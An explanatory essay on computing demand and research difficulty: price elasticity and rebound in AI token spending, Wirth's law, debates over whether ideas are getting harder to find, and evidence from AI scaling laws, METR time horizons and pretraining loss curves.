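Economists study the same behaviour under the name of rebound. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power found so many new uses. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, explain that the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity ε stays constant, use is proportional to price^(−ε) and spending to price^(1−ε). Halving the price then has these effects:

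| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

If the price elasticity of demand for a resource is below 1, people use more of it as it gets cheaper but spend less on it overall. If the elasticity is above 1, their use grows so much that spending rises, which is the case Jevons described. Blinn's law corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, with spending measured in hours of machine time instead of money. The same is true of a user who always waits three hours, however fast the computer is.

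For rented cloud computing, Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013 and more recent estimates between about 0.5 and 0.94. For AI, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues put the short-run elasticity just above 1 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), which they thought left limited scope for the Jevons effect.

For much of 2026, the AI market still looked like a strong example of this. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that by June the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. On OpenRouter, a platform through which developers use many companies' models, the average price per token fell by 83% between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, while paid use grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold, according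 to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

Then spending stopped keeping up with token use. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. In the last four weeks of that period, paid token use rose by 39% while spending didn't rise. Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, kept their token spending flat through August and September while their use kept growing. Ramp's lead economist, quoted in Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), said that by late November the companies that used AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

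The 5.5 probably reflects better products more than lower prices. Over the same months models improved and agents spread, and either would have raised use at any given price. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts agents' share of its tokens at 19% in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Agents also re-read their own work dozens or even hundreds of times during a task, so 44 times as many tokens doesn't mean 44 times as much finished work. It doesn't mean 44 times as much computing either, because models differ in how much hardware they need for each token.

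Buyers have also used lower prices to get higher quality. The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a later article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. In a passage quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the article describes firms switching to more capable models as prices fell. On their scale, the median capability of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

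*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that this demand has no natural limit, because a model that reasons step by step can always use more computing to get a better answer. Answers may keep improving this way, but buyers also consider price, and Ramp's economist observed that a fairly cheap model now gets a lot of work done. In the autumn figures, roughly constant budgets were buying more and more tokens, which implies an elasticity close to 1. Use was still growing fast, so the figures don't show people losing interest in AI.

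### Software that uses up the speed

A constant wait can also come from waste. The time a task takes is

waiting time = operations needed × overhead / speed of the computer

where overhead is the ratio of the operations the software carries out to those the task needs. If computers become a hundred times faster and the wait stays the same, either users have taken on a hundred times as much work or the software has become a hundred times as wasteful, or some mixture of the two. A stopwatch can't tell which.

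*A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), by the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, popularised what is now known as Wirth's law: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Wirth credited the rule to a colleague named Reiser. Around 1970 a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes of memory, and by 1995 editors needed about a hundred times as much to do what Wirth considered the same job. He accepted that harder problems need more complicated programs, but he objected to complexity that programmers had created themselves. Software companies added almost any feature a customer wanted, and every customer then had to run software that included them all. Companies also rushed to be first to market, which left no time for simplifying.

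Wirth and a colleague had spent three years building a counterexample called Oberon, a complete operating system. Its core, including an editor and a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), took up less than 200 kilobytes. They kept it small partly by leaving out graphics and icons, which Wirth thought inessential but many users liked.

Wirth's numbers measure program size, though, while the law is about speed. Intel's processors became 335 times more powerful between 1978 and 1993, so an editor a hundred times larger could still have responded faster than the old one. Complaints about actual waiting times from those years are mostly anecdotes. In a 1996 mailing-list message, Eugene Leitl recalled a home computer that started up in about one second, ready for programming, and complained about everything a newer machine had to load first. His message suggests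 that people could wait longer to begin the same work on a better computer, but it is one person's memory of two machines that did different things at start-up, and it doesn't show how common this was.

Extra speed can also go unused because nobody knows how to use it. Slater (1998), a columnist on microprocessors, thought PCs were probably fast enough to run a truly useful writing assistant if someone could write the software. The writing assistants that eventually worked were language models, and training GPT-3 would have taken the fastest computer of 1998 thousands of years. A 1998 PC was therefore far too slow for this method, and several more doublings in speed would have made no visible difference.

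### When the larger problem is worth it

People who use a faster computer to solve a larger problem get more done, even if they wait just as long. How much progress they make depends on what the extra size lets them do, so waiting time alone doesn't measure it.

One test is to ask how long the old problem would take on the new machine. If Pixar's computers really were 300 times faster in 2005, they could have rendered a *Toy Story* frame in 24 seconds. Pixar chose to spend 15 hours on a more detailed frame, and paid for the computers to do it. That is good evidence that the studio valued the detail more than the time. It is weaker evidence that audiences valued the detail, because a studio may need more realistic hair mainly to keep up with its rivals.

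The test fails when the people who choose the larger job don't pay for it. In early 2026, companies including Meta and Amazon encouraged their staff to use AI, and some employees began "tokenmaxxing", or using as much of it as they could. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and has since capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. The test also fails for ordinary software, because users usually get the new features whether they want them or not and can't easily run the old version.

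Even users who pay for their own computing can misjudge how much they will gain from solving a larger problem. A finer weather grid helps if the coarse one blurred storms that matter to the forecast. But if most of the error comes from poor measurements of today's weather, the finer grid mainly adds detail without correcting the forecast.

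## Whether discoveries take more research effort than they used to

A computer user can choose not to take on a larger problem, but researchers have less choice, because once someone has made a discovery, the next person has to find a different one. If the remaining discoveries take more work, a field needs more and more people to keep making them at the same rate.

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this in computer chips, farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. They measured

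research productivity = yearly growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate is a percentage, such as the yearly rise in crop yields. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers at the time. If that wage is $100,000, a company that spends $50 million on research counts as having 500 researchers, even if much of the money went to equipment. Dividing by the wage corrects for rising pay. It also partly accounts for differences in ability, since someone who earns twice the average counts as two researchers.

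### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

| Field | Research effort | Progress | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18 times as much | steady, about 35% a year | fell 7% a year |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 6 to 24 times | steady, about 1.5% a year | fell 4% to 8% a year |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | about 9 times | nearly twice as many a year | fell 3.5% a year |
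| US economy, since the 1930s | about 20 times | slower growth | fell about 5% a year |

The range for crops comes from different crops and different ways of counting the research. The method of counting also matters for cancer, where the years of life saved fell by 0.6% a year per scientific publication but by 5.7% a year per clinical trial. According to Nintil, a blog about science and technology, Böeing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and found declines in Germany and China too.

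Moore's law is an example of fast technological progress that became harder to sustain. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady exponential rate because the research effort behind it also grew exponentially. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled roughly 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so keeping the same pace took about 15% more research after each doubling. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the one before. The tenth would have taken seven years, and density would have doubled only about ten times by 2014.

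Chip research effort rose 15% per doubling, which is low compared with farming. Crop yields rose by about 80% in forty years, while research effort rose 6 to 24 times. At that rate, doubling yields takes roughly 8 to 40 times as much research. Research productivity fell about as fast in both fields, but chip researchers achieved about 21 doublings with their extra effort, compared with less than one for crop researchers.

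### Why steady progress might be normal

After hearing about an early version of these results at a conference, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued on the blog Slate Star Codex that constant progress from exponentially growing effort should be the default assumption, because the alternative leads to absurd predictions. The early version showed that output per researcher had fallen 25-fold since 1930. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, 2% a year would have become 50%, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million by 2018. Psychology began with perhaps ten people, who produced, say, ten revolutionary insights in a generation. At that rate, its roughly hundred thousand experimenters today would produce a hundred thousand, which nobody expects.

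These examples are convincing evidence that growth isn't proportional to the number of researchers, but they don't show that progress should stay constant rather than speed up a little. If growth rose with the square root of the number of researchers, a 25-fold increase in researchers would have raised growth from 2% to 10%, which is very fast but not ridiculous.

A simple chance model does produce constant progress. Suppose every research project gives a random result, and a field advances only when a project beats all the earlier ones. The tenth project has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has one in a hundred. The expected number of advances from N projects is therefore

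1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which comes to 2.9 for 10 projects, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.3 advances, whatever the field's size. Alexander's example of marathon running resembles this. The number of local marathons rose from two in 1900 to more than 800, and the world's population grew fivefold, but record times fell at a steady or slowing rate. The model leaves out the way researchers build on each other's work, which improves the results that later projects can expect.

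### Taking the best discoveries first

In the chance model, researchers don't know which projects will succeed. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) assumed that they do, and that each one picks the most rewarding work still available. In his model, every possible discovery has an impact and requires a certain amount of effort, and every researcher has the same amount of effort available. The small version below has seven discoveries and gives each researcher 10 points of effort.

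| Discovery | Impact | Effort | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | first researcher |
| B | 80 | 3 | first researcher |
| C | 70 | 5 | first researcher |
| D | 60 | 6 | second researcher |
| E | 40 | 4 | second researcher |
| F | 50 | 10 | third researcher |
| G | 20 | 9 | fourth researcher |

The first researcher achieves a total impact of 240, the second 100, the third 50 and the fourth 20. All four are equally able and differ only in when they arrived.

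Chollet simulated this with 100 discoveries, assigned each a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100, and gave each researcher 100 points of effort to use. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's impact was 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and concluded that exponentially growing effort produces linear progress.

The numbers fit a square root much better than an exponential decline, though. The second researcher achieved 39% as much as the first, but the third achieved 79% as much as the second, and an exponential decline would keep that ratio constant. If n researchers together achieve 800 × √n, the first three contribute 800, 331 and 254. Impact grows as the square root of effort because when researchers halve the impact they demand per point of effort, twice as many discoveries become worth making, and these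 take twice as much effort on average. Total effort therefore quadruples while total impact doubles.

Chollet's simulation gives a power law with an exponent of ½. If effort doubled every ten years, impact would double every twenty, and progress would still be exponential until the discoveries ran out, which would happen quickly. The simulated field has a hundred discoveries at an average of 50 points each, so they take 5,000 points, or fifty researchers' careers. If the first generation had one researcher and each later one had twice as many as the last, the sixth generation would make the last discovery. Linear progress requires the stronger assumption that each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next one. Chollet does say this, and it may be true, but the simulation doesn't produce it. He used random numbers because he had no data on real discoveries.

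### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a different reason for rising difficulty in a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they were answering Kurzweil, who expected the 21st century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. The economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. Under it, research gets harder because each answer makes the subject larger, rather than because the good discoveries run out, as in Chollet's model.

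Their main example was the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, which the complexity brake makes unlikely.

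In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen hadn't dealt with the arguments in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. He answered the brain example by arguing that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome has to contain it. The compressed genome is about 50 million bytes, and he attributed about half of that to the brain. He also cited the 43-million-fold speed-up in production planning as evidence that software improves quickly, though that was an unusually favourable case.

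The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design has to be, but the design could still be hard to work out. A short program can behave in ways that take decades to understand, and the genome describes how to grow a brain, not how the finished brain thinks.

Allen and Greaves were wrong that AI would require a detailed theory of the brain. Developers built language models without one, by training them on huge amounts of text. This let them avoid the complexity brake, which may well still apply to neuroscience.

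### Percentages or absolute steps

Bloom and colleagues compare a growth rate, which is a percentage, with the number of researchers, which is a plain count. Many people at Alexander's conference asked whether this was fair. If research productivity were measured as transistors added per researcher, it would have risen more than 10,000-fold since 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes the same objection. It accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by the paper's measure, but asks why that measure should be the benchmark.

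Michael Webb, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a discovery naturally improves a chip by a percentage. A new material that lets engineers fit 5% more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip had a hundred before or a million. This is a good answer for chips, but it is less obviously right for medicine, where a new treatment might add two years to a patient's life, and those years aren't worth less because people already live longer.

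The choice of unit can also hide progress. A reader of Alexander's post pointed out that the power a car needs at high speed grows roughly as the cube of its speed. Going from 150 to 400 kilometres an hour therefore takes about 19 times as much power, though the increase looks modest on a graph of speed.

Matt Clancy reviewed the debate for the OECD in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found considerable agreement that, measured this way, constant research effort doesn't bring constant growth. The dispute is over why that is and how much it matters.

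### Crowded fields and new ones

Crowding can lower research productivity even if the remaining discoveries are no harder to make. When two laboratories race to the same result, the loser's work adds little. Suppose useful effort grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. An 18-fold increase in researchers would then bring only 4.2 times as much useful effort, so crowding, rather than harder discoveries, would explain part of the fall in productivity. Shrinking the field would raise productivity per person if crowding were the cause, but not if the easy discoveries had run out.

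A growing field may also have to hire less able people. Some people at the conference thought that a few outstanding researchers do nearly all the important work and would have joined the field anyway. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Ekerdt and Wu in which average productivity falls as more people move into research from other jobs, but only until the shift ends. Bloom's method adjusts for wages, which removes part of this effect to the extent that less able researchers earn less.

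Alexander doubted that talent could explain much of the long-run pattern, since a larger population should also contain more geniuses. He preferred the explanation that people had already made the easy discoveries. In the 1670s, a man studying his own urine discovered phosphorus, the first element found in modern times. Discovering element 117 took an international team, an accelerator in Tennessee, and a reactor and another accelerator in Russia. A historical linguist who read the post thought both explanations were partly true, because competent people can make large discoveries in a young field, but after that only very able and dedicated people can make the next ones.

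New fields bring new easy discoveries. The transistor gave engineers decades of work on its uses, none of which was available to chemists in the 1670s. Chollet replies that fields also become harder to found, so the same model applies to founding them. Bloom and colleagues have better evidence, because their figures for the whole economy include every new industry, and research productivity fell there too.

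But a study of established fields such as chips, crops and drugs can still mislead, because it would miss most of the shift of breakthrough patents away from manufacturers. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers' share of US breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66%.

### Measuring disruption

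Some researchers have tried to measure the importance of discoveries from citations. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive for decades in every major field. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) explains that they used the CD index, which runs from −1 for work that builds on what came before to +1 for work that makes it obsolete. For a given paper,

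CD = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

N₁ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, N₂ the number that cite both, and N₃ the number that cite only its references. With counts of 6, 2 and 2, the score is 0.4. The idea is that scientists stop citing older work once a better paper has replaced it.

The score also depends on how many references authors list. If they list more, they are more likely to cite a paper's predecessors along with it, and N₂ and N₃ rise. *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all* describes how Petersen and colleagues corrected for this "citation inflation" and found that disruptiveness may have increased between 2005 and 2015. Holst and colleagues found that a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 if anyone cites it, and that missing references were more common in older records. In 2026 Jens Newig and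 thirteen co-authors published another paper disputing the reported decline.

Given these problems, the disruption scores add little evidence that discoveries are getting harder. Bloom's result doesn't rely on citation data, so the criticisms don't affect it.

### New evidence from firms

Bloom's method infers the supply of ideas from economic growth, so if farmers don't buy better seeds, crop yields stagnate and the seed researchers look unproductive. Fort and colleagues therefore counted patents instead. They linked US patents to census records of every American firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled over the period while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, much as Bloom and colleagues had found. But patents per dollar of research rose.

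Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, puts the rise at about 50%, though with some uncertainty about whether the ratio rose at all. Breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests other inventors followed it.

Fort and colleagues also measured how a firm's patenting changed when it raised its research spending. In the late 1970s, doubling the spending was associated with about 20% more patents, and by the mid-2010s with about 39% more. These are correlations, so other changes at the firms could explain some of the extra patents. Returns within each firm still diminish, since twice the money buys much less than twice the patents, but they diminish less than they used to.

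Part of the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues comes from their measuring growth in percentages. Suppose a million dollars always buys one patent. When the world has 100 patents, the next one adds 1%, but when it has 1,000, the next one adds only 0.1%. Percentage growth per dollar has fallen tenfold, although patents per dollar haven't changed. Patents per dollar can therefore hold steady or rise while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls. Patents also cover only some ideas, and firms may patent more readily than they once did. On the second point, though, Fort and colleagues found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link hadn't weakened.

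In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied profits and output in US manufacturing. They thought it odd that research productivity in private firms could fall by 8% to 10% a year, as Bloom's figures imply, without managers noticing and cutting their research budgets. In census data from 1976 to 2018, they found that the return on an extra dollar of research had roughly doubled. They also inferred that innovations were becoming obsolete sooner because rivals' research had become more effective too. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and faced more than 18 rivals before Lotus replaced it as market leader in 1983.

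A firm can profit from research by taking customers from a rival, but the economy gains less from that than the firm does, so firms can earn high returns on research while national growth stays slow. Asterisk suggests that the problem lies in markets, where less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones. The average patent also adds less to its owner's stock-market value than it once did.

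The new studies seriously challenge the idea that researchers have become worse at producing inventions. But the economy spends far more on research than it used to and isn't growing any faster. The market explanation is also weak for chips, because manufacturers adopted each generation quickly and the figures measure the chips themselves.

### When machines supply the effort

Progress doesn't have to slow down as discoveries get harder. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that the growth rate depends on the balance between the two. Growth has accelerated over the long run, so people have usually improved at finding ideas faster than ideas have become harder to find, though the last fifty years are an exception.

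One of those improvements was growth in the number of researchers, which can't continue forever. Someone at Alexander's conference objected that science must stagnate once everyone who could be a researcher already is one. Alexander replied that exponential trends, including Moore's law, have often outlasted common-sense objections. But some have ended. A reader noted that the top speed of human travel rose very quickly from the 1840s to the late 1960s and then stopped rising.

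Alexander's other reply was that AI might do the research. AI researchers at the time expected this to begin in about thirty years, but within eight years AI systems were solving open mathematical problems by the hundred. Bloom's finding doesn't limit how much research effort machines could supply. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, enough to rise 18-fold in a little over three years. If research effort grew that fast, it would far exceed what a steady Moore's law requires.

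That condition is doubtful. Bloom's count of effective researchers includes spending on laboratories and equipment, which more AI systems wouldn't replace. A crop trial takes a growing season no matter how many systems help design it. Thousands of copies of one AI model might also duplicate each other's work more than human teams do.

The finding also gives no reason to expect discoveries to stay as easy for machines as they are at first. Chollet argued that a self-improving AI would slow almost to a stop unless its computing resources grew exponentially, in which case it might progress linearly. But that result depends on his assumption that each discovery is worth less than the last by a fixed factor, and his own simulation didn't support that assumption. Whether AI could accelerate its own improvement depends on the returns to research effort, which is the number of times a technology's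 efficiency doubles when the total research behind it doubles.

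## What AI systems show about computing power and difficulty

In AI, developers can measure what extra computing power buys, because they train many small models before they pay for a large one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that pretraining loss falls as a small power of the computing power used in training:

loss = L₀ × C^(−0.05)

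Here C is the training compute and L₀ is a constant. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate the loss. A model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss for that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 25%, the loss would be 1.39. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a sample of text.

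Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.

| Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 |
| 10× | 2.67 |
| 100× | 2.38 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts an AI model's loss by 11%, so equal percentage improvements always require the same multiple of computing power. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considered this a very poor return, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. On his view, AI is a good example of the claim that the difficulty of interesting problems grows as fast as computing power.

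But no model could reach a loss of zero, because people like many things besides chocolate and no model could predict with certainty which one a writer will name. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by adding a floor to the formula. They estimated the floor at 1.69 for their data. With their exponents, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks roughly as C^(−0.15). Halving that gap takes about 90 times as much computing power, which is still a lot but far less than a million times.

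Small falls in loss can also make a large difference over a long piece of text. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released four years later, had a loss of 0.761, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 47%. Over 100 tokens, the newer model gives the whole passage a probability about nine billion times higher. This ratio doesn't measure how much better the model is, because a program can be useful without matching the original word for word. But it does show why reducing the loss by a quarter could improve a model by far more than a quarter. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking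 results in mathematics.

Nobody could have predicted those results from the scaling law, though. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Judging Ord's argument therefore requires a measure of the tasks themselves.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

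Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, which they calculated in five steps.

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer could score. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.
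2. They timed people with relevant expertise, using more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
3. They had each AI system attempt the tasks and recorded how often it succeeded.
4. For each system, they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, relating the chance of success p to the task's length t.
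5. They found the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

where a and b are numbers chosen to fit the system's results. At 50%, p / (1 − p) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). For a system with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, measuring t in minutes, that comes to 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Its chances on other tasks would be:

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
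|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 65% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 35% |
| 8 hours | 15% |

So a system with a time horizon of about an hour still fails one in five tasks that take a person 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, where the task length at which systems succeeded 80% of the time was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. One of the paper's main authors pointed out in a later post for METR that when AI systems solve a task, they are usually much faster than people.

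### Task length against computing power

The first estimate, based on 13 systems released between 2019 and 2025, was that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but growth since 2023 came out faster. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), gave a doubling time of 3.6 months.

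| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, systems since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, systems since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Training compute for frontier language models has doubled about every 5.2 months since 2020. If task length follows a power law in training compute, the exponent is the doubling time of compute divided by the doubling time of task length. For the seven-month trend in task length, the exponent is 5.2/7, or about 0.74, so each doubling of compute multiplied task length by about 1.7. At the November rate, the exponent is 1.4 and the multiplier is about 2.7.

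The task-length horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, which counts against the claim. If each doubling of computing power had added the same number of minutes, task length would have grown at a steady rate. Instead, the horizon's last doubling added about six hours, more than all its earlier doublings over that period combined.

Progress sped up even when counted in doublings of task length instead of added hours. A supporter of the claim could argue for counting doublings, because going from one hour to two might be as big an achievement as going from eight to sixteen. Each improvement would then take a fixed multiple of the computing power behind the last one, as the claim requires. But that multiple has shrunk. Doubling the task length came with 2.5 times as much training compute at the seven-month pace, and with 1.6 times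 as much at the November pace. Hours also matter to someone who pays for work, because sixteen hours of it costs twice as much as eight.

Ord has suggested a simple model of the horizon in which a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, however long the task is. Halving this failure rate doubles the horizon, so exponential growth in task length would mean that the failure rate was halving at regular intervals. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that systems improved largely by becoming more reliable and recovering better from mistakes. The model is only rough, because it implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the measured figure was a fifth. But it explains how a system could take on much longer tasks without each part of the task becoming harder.

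### How far to trust the horizons

The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one system. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The range is wide because the system could do nearly everything in the test, leaving few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, with the rest estimated.

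*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

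The doubling time should hold up better. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

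The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so systems may have crossed that range without improving much. But they didn't dispute the exponential growth, and their method doesn't assume it, because it doesn't use the systems' release dates.

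The largest doubt is whether other kinds of work follow the same trend. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. The November update included tasks that call for more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which AI systems designed new tests for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

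In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), who made the argument from chemistry, criticised the horizons on similar grounds. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, the horizon for real work would grow at the same rate as the one for tests but trail it by about five doublings, or about a year and a half at the November pace. But Naam also found that between June and October, the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, exponential growth in computing power will still lengthen the tasks AI can do in real jobs, but considerably more slowly than METR's chart suggests. The evidence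 for this slower growth covers only four months at one company, though, and Naam's comparison used horizons inferred from a capability index instead of direct measurements.

### The loss curves of 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders could follow what AI systems did but not their pretraining loss. Then Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

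A scaling law with steadily growing computing power can't produce a bend like that. If computing power multiplies by the same factor every year, loss should fall by about the same percentage every year, or by a shrinking percentage as it approaches the floor. So something other than steady growth in computing power must have caused the bend, or the measurements are misleading.

Ord suspected that the measurements were at fault. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI used only a small amount of code. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token goes up even when the model hasn't got worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later fall in loss look more sudden.

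A different explanation is that OpenAI's gains arrived late and all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary improvements that had accumulated, and then did several larger training runs with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proof but considers this the explanation that others must improve on.

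A rough calculation supports gw. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of 6.4% a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the 2020 scaling law would predict a fall of 7.7% a year from computing power alone. The four years therefore look unremarkable as a whole, with too little progress before 2026 and a lot of catching up afterwards. However, the scaling law's exponent comes from different text, and OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of the question.

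Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on December 4, and they show a much milder change. Anthropic measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes, not the values, are comparable with OpenAI's.

| Period | Models compared | Fall in loss | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.034 | 0.027 |
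| June 2024 to April 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview | 0.029 | 0.016 |
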